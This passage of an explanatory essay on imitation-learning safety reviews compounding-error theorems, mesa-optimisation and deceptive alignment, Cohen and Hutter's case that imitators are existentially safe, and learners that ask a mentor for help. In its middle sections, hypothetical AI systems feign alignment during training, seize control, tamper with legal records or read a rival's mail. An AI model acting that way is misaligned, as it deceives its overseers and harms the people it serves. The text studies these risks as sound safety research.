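| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments. In the video game Pong, they added a small on-screen symbol showing the expert's previous move. The system trained to copy the expert then predicted the expert's held-out moves better but scored fewer points.

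De Haan and colleagues proposed finding out by experiment which cues matter. If someone switched the brake light on and off by hand, the driver's braking would not change, showing that the light does not cause it. They trained a single network that could act on any chosen subset of the cues. They then either asked the expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions, or ran the network with different subsets and favoured the cues that earned high scores. The method that asked the expert needed orders of magnitude fewer answers than DAgger.

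The brake-light network's failure is a competence error, because the network isn't skilfully pursuing some other aim. It resembles a wrong-goal error, though, in that two rules fitted the training data and the network learned the wrong one.

### When a longer task need not be harder to copy

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how many complete demonstrations a learner needs, and found that the number need not depend on the task's length. Earlier analyses had counted wrong actions, but they analysed a learner that maximises the log probability of the expert's actions, the same objective used for the email assistant and for language models in general.

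The log probabilities of the actions in a demonstration add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so this learner is fitting entire runs. The chance that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a run is the same whichever of them is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. A learner that rarely disagrees with the expert during the expert's runs will therefore rarely disagree with the expert during its own.

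For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that

expert's average reward − learner's average reward ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward a run can earn, N is the number of policies the learner chooses from, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Suppose a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the learner has a million policies to choose from and 10,000 demonstrations. With 95% confidence, the learner's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

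The result needs several conditions:

- One of the candidate policies must match the expert.
- The learner must use the same network at every step, because separate networks would make log N grow with the length of the task.
- The total reward must not grow with length. If every step earns up to 1, then R equals T and the possible loss grows linearly.
- The expert must be consistent. If the expert's actions vary at random and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

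In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the learner's relative performance worse. A simplified text-generation test gave broadly the same result, though less clearly.

This matters for language-model agents, which may take hundreds of steps to finish a programming task. They use the same network at every step and choose from a fixed list of word fragments, so their losses don't necessarily grow with the square of the task's length. But human writers are not consistent experts, and the guarantee covers only tasks drawn from the same source as the demonstrations.

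The damage also depends on whether the agent can undo its mistakes. An agent that misreads an instruction at step 3 might base the next 200 steps on the misreading. If a failing test exposes the error early, the agent can repair it with little work, and the u in DAgger's bound is small. If the agent has deleted the only copy of a file, u is large. Reinforcement learning may help because it trains the agent on its own runs, including some that have already gone wrong.

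### Why steering is harder to copy than text

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can grow much faster in robots and vehicles. A steering angle can take any value, so a learner may almost never match the expert exactly, choosing 2.01 degrees, for example, where the expert chose 2. Foster and colleagues count any difference as a disagreement, so their argument gives no useful guarantee here.

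The first theorem concerns systems that look very forgiving. It has four conditions:

- The learner sees only the expert's demonstrations, and doesn't know exactly how the system responds to each action.
- The expert always acts the same way in the same state, and both the expert's actions and the system's responses change smoothly.
- The system is *stable* with or without the expert in control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially.
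- The copier's average action also changes smoothly and depends only on the current state. Any random variation in its actions is the same in every state.

Some tasks that meet these conditions are easy to learn on the expert's own data, but the copier makes much larger errors when it takes control. Over T steps, its error is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the achievable copying error, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but it doesn't show that most tasks are like this.

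The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. A copier that did nothing would keep both stable, but it would not be copying the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe a simpler version, in which the system is unstable if left alone. Suppose a robot's distance from its path is multiplied at each step by either 1.05 or −1.05, and the copier cannot tell which. A correction proportional to the distance helps in one case and makes the other worse. The best compromise is no correction, which lets a distance of 1 millimetre grow to about 13 centimetres in 100 steps.

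A second theorem drops the requirement that the system be stable without control. The expert can still keep it stable, but the copier's error can double at every step until it reaches a ceiling. The result holds for every learning method that has only the expert's demonstrations, including methods whose copiers act randomly or remember everything that has happened. The theorem requires the system to have a minimum number of dimensions, which grows with the logarithm of the task's length.

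Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the hard but stable case. As training went on, the copier's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. Random inputs did better than any of the learned controllers.

They also found that ordinary copying works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert keeps the system stable. The total error then grows only in proportion to the task's length.

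### Two remedies that robot builders already used

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why two common practices in robotics prevent this exponential growth. One is *action chunking*, in which the controller predicts several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. This helps because every check is a chance to react wrongly to an earlier error. If the system is stable without control, small errors fade while the chunk runs. Zhang and colleagues prove that for such systems, with long enough chunks, the total error is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task.

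In a test on a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate drastically. Carrying out the actions without checking mattered much more than predicting a long sequence. But chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not stable without feedback.

For systems like HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The robot carries out the noisy actions, but the researchers record the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. When a system is trained on a mixture of demonstrations with and without noise, its error grows at most linearly with the task's length.

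On HalfCheetah, this method matched DAgger without needing the expert to return for further rounds. It also worked reliably on a simulated humanoid, where DAgger sometimes did worse. When Zhang and colleagues recorded the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones, strong noise made the copier perform badly. The method resembles Pomerleau's use of shifted images, except that his software calculated the corrections and here the expert supplies them.

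### What safe demonstrations leave out

A system trained to copy a driver who never leaves the road gets no examples of how to return to it. Safe demonstrations therefore do not ensure safe behaviour, and a very skilled expert may even leave larger gaps in the data than a clumsy one. The resulting failures, such as the kart falling off its track and the car braking only when its own brake light was already on, are competence errors and drift, not attempts to work against anyone. A car with that braking fault could still kill a pedestrian.

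The first step of Christiano's argument is that people would not choose disaster. Drift can cause a disaster even if this is true. A van can leave the road after a series of slightly wrong steering commands, none of which is a choice to crash. Safety then depends mostly on the third step, correction, which is fairly easy in a van moving at 4 miles per hour and much harder at 55.

ALVINN and the game-playing copiers turned camera or screen images directly into actions. They did not plan ahead or search for high scores, so they had little opportunity to make wrong-goal or exploited errors. A system that copies people's planning might have more opportunity to make them.

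## Whether a system that copies human planners acquires goals of its own

ALVINN copied steering, which takes little planning, but other human behaviour takes much more. The manager in the email example may spend two weeks working out how to win back a lost customer, and the emails that follow make sense only as steps in that plan. To predict them well, an imitator may have to do some planning itself. If it plans skilfully towards a goal slightly different from the manager's, it makes a wrong-goal error.

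### Why a predictor of people might contain a planner

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, explained in a discussion with Christiano how this could happen. Suppose a system has to predict a person's answer to a hard mathematics question. The person will break the question into parts and solve each one, and the system may have to do the same. If it picks unhelpful parts, it will need an enormous amount of computing power. Taylor thought pattern recognition might be enough to predict the result of a minute's thought, but probably not two weeks' worth. A system that can select which thoughts are worth pursuing over two weeks is already about as good a planner as the person.

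Christiano mostly agreed that a good predictor of people would contain something like a planner. He also accepted that if developers found such a predictor by training, without designing the planner, they would not understand how it worked.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *mesa-optimisation* for cases where a trained network itself searches for whatever best serves some objective. There is some evidence that networks can learn to do this. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a board. The network had no built-in planner, but researchers could read plans for solving whole levels from its internal state, and the plans seemed to develop through something like a search. That network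 learned from rewards, so the result doesn't show that imitation also produces planners.

Even defenders of imitation expect it to produce some kind of planner. Michael Cohen, who later co-wrote the most detailed case for the safety of imitators, said in an online exchange that something would have gone very wrong if copying people did not produce one. But he expected the planner to be lazy and cautious, because people are. The dispute is mainly about what goals the planner would have and how hard it would pursue them.

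### How the goal could come out wrong

Yudkowsky's objection about utility maximisers concerns a predictor that models people too simply. If the predictor treats the manager as maximising expected *utility*, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is, it needs a formula for utility, and many formulas could fit the archive. In an unfamiliar situation, the formula it has learned might give the highest score to an action that the manager would hate and could not undo.

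In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose which information to acquire and which problem-solving strategies to use. For an AI that imitates humans, the worry is that the part directing its attention would aim at accurate predictions and find that controlling humanity was a good way to get them.

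Taylor also described an argument by Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher. A predictor is more likely to infer what a person is aiming at and then use its own planning ability to work out how to achieve it than to simulate the person's body and brain in physical detail, which is possible in principle but would take far too much computation. Inferring aims and planning are separate skills, and the predictor might be excellent at planning but mediocre at recognising aims. It would predict most plans well in training and then occasionally produce a very good plan for the wrong aim.

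For example, the email assistant might infer from the archive that the manager wants as few open complaints as possible. It might then respond to the £40,000 legal threat by finding a clever way to remove the claim from the records. Taylor thought the danger came from predictors that were only somewhat accurate, and that a very accurate one would be safe. She said she was trying to present the strongest version of Soares's argument, but was not completely convinced by it.

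Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, gives a short argument based on simplicity:

1. A flexible model that prefers simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process that produces them. That process involves planning.
2. The model probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It might therefore end up planning towards something people don't want, and such a planner would probably seek things that help with many goals, such as resources and influence.

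Krueger gives the example of a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead. A system that imitates this person might learn to plan but not learn the limit. For example, if it copies a manager who plans to the end of the financial year, it might learn "choose the steps with the best results" because that rule is shorter than "choose the steps with the best results by the end of March". A planner with no end date has much more reason to accumulate money and influence.

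Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. He noted that mistakes in imitating a person might be fairly harmless, and that developers could try to restrict the model so it could not learn planning-like solutions.

The remaining argument concerns *deceptive alignment*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a mesa-optimiser that understands its training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end. Applied to imitators, the argument is that a planner inside the network works out that it is in training, outputs what a person would do so that training does not change its goal, and acts on that goal after deployment. Unlike the imitator in Soares's argument, which makes a mistake about the person, this network could predict the person perfectly and still do something else, and more examples of the person's behaviour might not reveal the problem.

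### Why seizing control would be a bad imitation

Christiano dismissed Yudkowsky's utility maximiser as a comically bad prediction of a person. He thought the question was how hard it would be for the system to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. He acknowledged that the mistake might look obvious to us only because we are humans predicting humans.

He had a more general answer to worries that a predictor would reason in some faulty way. For any such predictor, a closely related one without the fault makes better predictions, and training will switch to it once there are examples on which the two differ. This seems right, but the fault can remain if the data contains no such examples.

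In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a broader argument, though only about the risk of human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had it. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell apart from a person. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. Training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from a human, which Cohen and Hutter consider a fundamentally safe target. They therefore want anyone who predicts a catastrophe to justify every step of their argument.

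Taylor had used similar reasoning in reply to Krueger. She considered a person who could take over an AI laboratory by force but never does. If a system imitating that person did so, a second network trained to tell the two apart should easily detect the difference. Taylor added that this network would have to be reliable in new situations, and that there might be subtler ways of taking control. She expected the real problems to be subtler than an imitator that has a wrong model of how people make decisions and then seizes power.

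When Grilo (2024) linked to a preprint of Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader agreed with the conclusion but objected to the argument. The reader argued that no person has ever controlled all of humanity because none could, which tells us little about what people would do if they had the chance. The reader thought imitators were probably safe because they would not become powerful enough, rather than because they would have humanlike motives.

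Grilo replied that few people want that much power, and that a good imitator would acquire power gradually, as people do. The reader doubted the first point, and expected at least 10% of people to take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance.

This objection weakens the first half of Cohen and Hutter's argument much more than the second. People's histories contain little evidence about how they would use unlimited power, but plenty of evidence that they don't want their families and friends to die. An imitator of an ambitious person might still become a tyrant without causing extinction.

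### Where the stories about inner planners break down

Two of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter rebut are less relevant here. In one, Christiano suggests that a predictor might come to believe that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data to manipulate it. The other is a story by Gwern Branwen in which an AI comes to see itself as a fictional superintelligence and acts like one.

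One answer to Yudkowsky's 2008 argument concerns how the part of the system that directs attention would model its own effects. This part chooses which computations to run, which makes the prediction better or worse. A model in which its choices affect only the computation explains everything that has happened so far. A model in which they also affect the rest of the world needs an extra component to describe effects that have never occurred. The simpler model is therefore more likely, and a planner that uses it has no reason to seek control over humanity.

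To compare its options, a planner has to work out what would happen under each one, including those it never takes. A good predictor of people might already have a detailed model of the Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter argue that this model isn't enough for planning, because it describes only what the computer actually does.

This reply is strongest for an imitator that learns only from a closed set of recordings. Language models learn from text that describes AI systems and their effects on people, and some of that text includes earlier models' outputs and people's responses to them. A planner inside a language model would therefore have much less to work out for itself, though it would still need a reason to apply that knowledge to its own choices.

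Yudkowsky made the related point in 2023 that a system that can simulate a human working out how to reach a goal must contain the ability to work that out. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that it leads to a takeover. They argue that predicting people requires only the planning that people do, which is often a bit lazy. A planning routine also needs someone or something to supply its goal, its possible actions and a model of their effects. If an imitator uses the routine to predict how a person would get computers manufactured, the routine produces a series of keystrokes, but nothing inside the imitator uses them to send emails or open a bank account.

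That is a good answer to the fear that an inner planner will take over the imitator, but it doesn't address Soares's argument. Soares describes an imitator that, without any takeover, misjudges what the person wants and outputs the resulting plan as its genuine prediction. If the developers have connected the imitator to a mail server, the emails in that plan are sent.

### Krueger's argument from simplicity

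Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument in a stronger form. They argue that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so at some point optimal planning will be an imitator's simplest description of some human actions. The imitator will then act optimally in similar situations, which typically means taking control of humanity to ensure X.

They reject two steps of the argument. The first is that optimal planning would ever be the simplest description of human actions. Even people who make a great effort, such as authors who agonise over a paper's wording for hours, are easy to distinguish from a planner that takes over the world to make sure it reaches its goal. The second is that the imitator would act optimally in similar situations. Training fits one model to all the data, and a model that copies humans in most contexts but plans optimally in a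 few would be oddly complicated. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to make any small change to the model that would fit the data better.

Cohen had already made part of this argument to Krueger in their online exchange. He did not think that humanlike planning towards roughly human goals would look anything like taking over the world, and he said that getting a person's values slightly wrong is very different from modelling them as completely indifferent to human life. Krueger answered that he was worried about superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler to describe than human planning. Cohen replied that the data would immediately rule out a superhuman planner, because such a planner would have taken over the world and the person being imitated had not.

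Krueger called this a very good argument but was unsure how decisive it was. He imagined a neural network that learns through sudden insights. It might discover general planning first and learn human limits and shortcuts later. Until it learned them, it would plan capably but lack human restraint.

This period may do no harm if developers deploy the network only after it has learned those limits. It matters more if they stop training too early or let the network act in the world while it is still learning. The network may also never learn the limits that apply in situations its data barely covers.

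### Whether a deceptive planner could survive training

Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and colleagues, in their paper, take their examples of deceptive alignment from reinforcement learning and claim only that it might happen. Hubinger has told Cohen and Hutter that the argument applies to any kind of machine learning. Cohen and Hutter reject two premises of the argument as it applies to systems that imitate humans.

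A planner inside the network exists only because it helps with predictions. For that purpose, it can treat its world as ending when the current computation ends, and it doesn't need to identify itself with any object in the physical world. Expecting it to see itself as a program on Earth that will outlast training, or to make long-term plans for its own future, requires extra assumptions.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the planner could protect itself from training. To imitate people in training, the network must contain a part that computes what a person would do. The deceptive planner's only useful job is to approve that part's output every time, and they write that "a rock could do that". Training should therefore replace the planner with a fixed "yes", or reuse its parameters for something that improves predictions. The planner cannot prevent this, because its only real choice is whether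 to approve.

Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design. For instance, the planner and the imitating part might share parameters. Even then, Cohen and Hutter expect training to erode the planner, much as a network that could recognise both pictures and music would lose its ability to recognise music if developers kept training it only on pictures. Experiments are needed to find out how quickly this would happen. A planner that always approves the right output causes no prediction errors, so training puts no direct pressure on the network to remove it. The pressure has to come from a preference for simpler networks or from competition for the same parameters.

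### A dataset that barely separates people from optimisers

Two systems can behave identically throughout training and still choose their actions in different ways. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses, one that searches for the best move and one that looks up each move in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the one with the table loses to almost anyone.

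The dispute over Krueger's argument depends on a similar case. Suppose the email archive records 1,000 decisions. In all but a few, the manager did exactly what a perfect planner for the firm's profit would have done with the same powers. In the exceptions, the manager gave up some profit, perhaps by telling a customer about a fault they would never have found. An imitator could learn one of three rules:

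- *Profit only:* take the most profitable action.
- *Profit with memorised exceptions:* take the most profitable action, except in the particular cases on a list.
- *Profit within limits:* take the most profitable action that respects the manager's standards of honesty and caution.

One standard way to weigh a rule's simplicity against its fit is to count bits. A longer rule takes more bits to write down, and an event takes more bits to record if the rule gave it a lower probability. An event with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. The best rule by this measure is the one with the lowest total.

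Suppose the manager's standards take 100 extra bits to describe. A rule that includes them gives each exception a probability of 1/2, so encoding it takes 1 bit. The profit-only rule gives each exception a probability of one in a million, so encoding it takes about 20 bits. A third rule memorises the exceptions. It uses 10 bits to pick each one out from the 1,000 decisions and 5 to state which of 32 possible replies the manager sent, or 15 bits per exception. All three rules predict the remaining decisions equally well, so those don't affect the comparison.

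| Rule | Extra bits with 5 exceptions | Extra bits with 20 exceptions | Action in a new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 100 | 400 | Most profitable |
| Profit with memorised exceptions | 75 | 300 | Most profitable |
| Profit within limits | 105 | 120 | What the manager would do |

A rival firm accidentally forwards the password to its own mail server. Nothing like this appears in the archive. An assistant following either of the first two rules reads the rival's mail if that is the most profitable option, while one following the third tells the rival about the mistake.

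With five exceptions, the simplest way to fit all the data is to keep the profit rule and memorise the exceptions. This matches every decision in the archive but still fails in the new context. With eight or more, learning the manager's limits is simpler. Krueger's worry therefore makes sense when the exceptions are few, and Cohen and Hutter's reply becomes convincing as the exceptions accumulate. Their point about cumbersome models doesn't help with five exceptions, because the profit rule covers nearly everything and the human behaviour is the special case.

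Cohen and Hutter would also deny that the manager's decisions were ever optimal for profit, since a truly optimal planner would try to take over the world. But an office manager has no realistic way to do that, and the most profitable option available may be the ordinary discount that the manager chose. This is the forum reader's distinction between what people want and what they are able to do. The rules may lead to different decisions only when the imitator has options that the manager never had.

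The size and variety of the data therefore matter a great deal. People constantly reveal their limits by going home at five, keeping inconvenient promises and passing up easy money. A model that learns from a large part of the internet has seen far more than eight examples of this, which favours Cohen and Hutter's argument. A firm that trains an assistant only on its most profitable deals would remove many of these examples. Cohen and Hutter doubt that anyone could assemble a dataset of purely optimal actions, because people cannot recognise them. But the firm could make this mistake just by sorting its deals by profit, even if it couldn't tell which actions were optimal.

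Neural networks don't count bits, so the real threshold could be very different from eight. Researchers could measure it by training imitators on archives with 5, 20 or 200 exceptions and then giving them new temptations. The result is hard to predict, since fine-tuning on narrow bad examples has made some language models behave maliciously well beyond those examples. Experiments would also have to establish whether models that predict people contain planners at all, and whether training gradually removes the parts of a planner that do nothing useful.

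### What happens when imitation is only the first stage

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to systems that only imitate. They consider the risk from these systems small, and much smaller than the risk from reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible. They recommend that regulators restrict long-term planners without putting the same burden on imitators.

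Cohen and Hutter's argument applies fairly directly to a language model that has only been through pretraining. It applies much less after reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever behaviour scores highly, whether or not a person would have acted that way. One critic of a safety plan based on the argument gave the example of a Pac-Man-playing system that learns from people who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind once developers train it to maximise its score. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping the trained system statistically close to the original imitator may not prevent this.

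The same critic thought developers would have a strong reason to go beyond imitation. A person can spend months learning a new field, and the critic doubted that a system trained only to imitate could do the same. Adding another way of learning might fix this, but Cohen and Hutter's argument would then no longer apply to the resulting system. The plan's author hoped that better imitators could copy how people learn as well as what they do.

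## Imitators that ask for help in unfamiliar situations

In Christiano's scheme of rare consultations, the system consults a person at random moments, so the email assistant would almost certainly answer the £40,000 legal threat alone, even if it had little basis for predicting what the manager would do. It would be better for the assistant to ask when its predictions are unreliable. An imitator cannot learn to do this from the manager's sent mail, so researchers have built asking into the learning algorithm and proved some results about how safe this makes the imitator.

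### Why a low average error rate is not enough

Under most guarantees in learning theory, the share of wrong predictions will become small, either on new cases that resemble the training data or over a long series of cases. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* argues that such guarantees are too weak when new cases may differ from the training data and a single wrong prediction can cause a catastrophe.

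Suppose the assistant makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. But suppose also that each mistake has a 1% chance of ruining the firm. The chance that the firm survives is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 after 10,000 decisions

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004 after a million decisions

The assistant's error rate falls tenfold, but the firm's ruin still becomes almost certain. A ruined firm can't benefit from the assistant's later good decisions, so the total risk of ruin has to stay small, and a falling average error rate doesn't ensure that.

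### Asking when the experts disagree

One way to limit the total risk is *"knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning*. The learner has a set of rules for predicting the answer, called experts. If all the experts that have done well so far agree, the learner gives their answer. Otherwise it asks for help and uses the reply to drop the experts that were wrong.

Suppose the assistant uses four experts to predict whether the manager would want to deal with a message personally. The first predicts "yes" if the message involves more than £1,000, the second if it is from a lawyer, and the third if either is true. The fourth never predicts "yes".

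| Message | Large sum | Lawyer | Either | Never | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about opening hours | no | no | no | no | Predicts "no" without asking |
| Invoice for £5,000 | yes | no | yes | no | Asks, hears "yes", drops "lawyer" and "never" |
| Lawyer wants a copy of a contract | no | dropped | yes | dropped | Asks, hears "yes", drops "large sum" |
| Legal threat over £40,000 | dropped | dropped | yes | dropped | Predicts "yes" without asking |

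Every question removes at least one expert, so a panel of four needs at most three questions, however many messages arrive. If one expert is always right, the assistant never makes a wrong prediction. In the version Arbital describes, the experts give probabilities, so the learner answers when those probabilities are close enough and gradually penalises experts for bad predictions.

The protection fails if no expert is right. Suppose the manager also wants to see anything from a former business partner. All four experts predict "no" for a friendly note from that partner, so the assistant confidently makes the same wrong prediction.

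Enlarging the panel to fix this can make the learner ask about everything. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe each message, which allows about a million kinds of message, and the panel contains every possible rule for sorting them. Each answer removes half of the remaining rules, but the rest still split evenly on every kind of message the manager hasn't judged, so the assistant has to ask about all million kinds. According to Arbital, it is hard to prove that KWIK learning works for anything much richer than a small panel or a class of linear predictors. Large neural networks probably have a similar problem because they are very flexible. Some networks that fit all the past data will usually disagree about a truly new message.

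### The pessimistic imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proposes a cautious imitator that can handle an infinite list of candidate models and a demonstrator who acts partly at random. Earlier guarantees, including those for DAgger, were for tasks that restart many times, but an assistant cannot restart its relationship with a client it has offended.

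Their *pessimistic imitator* works as follows:

1. It gives each candidate model of the demonstrator a starting weight. The weights add up to 1.
2. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. Here α is a small number that the developers choose.
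4. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any plausible model gives.
5. It acts according to these lowest probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

In symbols, with π′ standing for a plausible model,

P(imitator chooses a itself) = min π′(a)

P(imitator asks) = 1 − Σ min π′(a)

where the sum runs over all actions a.

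Suppose that α is 0.01 and the email assistant has three models of the manager, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They make very different predictions about the legal threat:

| Response | Model A (0.6) | Model B (0.3) | Model C (0.1) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward it to the firm's lawyer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reply to the sender | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Pay the claim | 0 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 |

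The lowest probabilities add up to 0.20, so the assistant asks the manager 80% of the time. It never pays the claim on its own, whereas an imitator that averaged the three models by weight would pay it 21.5% of the time.

If the assistant asks and the manager forwards the letter, the weights become 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and all three models are still plausible. If a second such letter gets the same answer, model B's weight falls to about 0.006, below the limit, and the chance of asking drops to 60%. A third identical answer removes model C, and the assistant then handles such letters alone. If the models had agreed from the beginning, as they might on a routine complaint, the assistant would hardly have asked.

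### Why unlikely disasters stay unlikely

As long as the true model of the demonstrator remains among the plausible ones, no action can become much more likely than it was under the demonstrator. Write d(a) for the probability that the demonstrator would choose action a, and θ for the chance that the imitator asks. The imitator's own probability of choosing a is a minimum over models that include the true one, so it is at most d(a). When the imitator asks, the demonstrator picks a with probability d(a). Altogether,

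P(a happens) ≤ d(a) + θ·d(a) = (1 + θ)·d(a)

The imitator has zero probability of taking an action that the demonstrator would never take. Over a series of decisions, it can make an outcome more likely than the demonstrator would, but only up to a limit. That limit is the product of one factor per decision, each equal to one plus the chance that the imitator asks for help. If those chances are 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and then zero, the limit is 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.6, or about 5.2. A disaster that the demonstrator had a one-in-a-million chance of causing would then have at most about a five-in-a-million chance under the imitator.

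The product stays small only if asking soon becomes rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

where the sum runs over all time steps, |A| is the number of possible actions, and w is the starting weight of the true model. Since the sum is finite, the chance of asking must fall towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking completely.

The bound is far too loose to use for planning. If model A is true in the example, the right-hand side is 156 million, so the assistant could ask about each of its first 156 million messages without violating the bound. The theorem about unlikely events covers whole histories and is looser still. It shows that the imitator's chance of causing an event goes to zero as the demonstrator's chance does, but extremely slowly. With the example's numbers, the formula gives a limit below 100% for a single decision only if the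 manager's chance is less than about 10^−234.

The imitator did much better in a small simulation by Cohen and colleagues, in which a travel agent chose types of restaurant for three fussy clients. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none did. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models and asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, averaged over 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation in roughly 12,000 of those steps, so it asked for help in about 4% of the steps where it had to recommend something.

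The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- One of the candidate models must match the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in many settings. They think it plausible, but have not proved, that a close match would also keep bad events unlikely.
- The developers must set α well below the starting weight of the true model, which they don't know. The chance that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most α/w. In the example this is 1.7% if model A is true and 10% if model C is. Making α smaller reduces this risk but leads to more asking.
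- For the result about unlikely events, an action must have the same effects whoever chose it. A client who gets angry on learning that a machine wrote the email breaks this assumption.

The most general version of this imitator considers every computer program that could describe a demonstrator, so it cannot be computed exactly. Cohen and colleagues point out that it becomes computable if every candidate program has to run within a strict time limit. Even then, it has to weigh a vast number of programs, so any practical version would be an approximation. Two of its designers have since proposed using this type of imitator as a baseline that reward-seeking systems are kept close to.

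### When a learner has to keep asking

The learner in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) judges whether a situation is unfamiliar by how far it is from earlier ones, rather than by weighing up models of the demonstrator. It can ask a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The learner never sees how risky its actions were, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

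Plaut and colleagues multiply each decision's probability of avoiding catastrophe to get the learner's overall chance of survival, which they compare with the mentor's. They also assume *local generalisation*, which means that if the mentor's action was right in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss of safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

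Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that for any learner that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions, there are settings where the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never does.

To see why, suppose that a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin flip has decided which. Asking in one section provides no information about any other. If the learner makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 times, at least 90% of the sections remain a mystery. It has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, which gives 450,000 wrong guesses. Local generalisation keeps each one cheap. With L equal to 1, the average risk is only 1 in 40,000. But the chance of surviving all of them is about

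e^(−450,000/40,000) ≈ 0.00001

This result does not hold if the mentor follows a simple enough type of rule. Consider "forward every claim above a certain amount", where only the amount is unknown. No such rule forwards a £1,000 claim and keeps back a £5,000 one, so an answer about one claim gives information about others. The *VC dimension* of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible pattern of answers matches some rule in the class. It is 1 for the rule about claims, but grows without limit in the example with sections.

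Plaut and colleagues prove that it is enough for the learner to know a class of rules that contains the mentor's and has finite VC dimension, if chance plays some part in which situations arise. If an adversary can choose the situations exactly, their proof needs a stricter condition on the class. The learner keeps weights on the candidate rules and updates them by asking for help at random moments, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is about to take, which limits the harm from each mistake. As the number of decisions grows, the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of decisions that need help both go to zero.

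That learner only tries to avoid catastrophe, which it could often do by achieving very little. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to a learner that also has to do a task well in a world it cannot reset. Many earlier analyses judge a learner only on how well it acts in the situations it reaches, so a learner that has ruined everything can still score perfectly, because nothing it does afterwards matters. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner's whole run with the mentor's, and prove that the learner's average performance approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often.

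The savings can be very small. If n numbers describe each situation, the number of questions over T decisions grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

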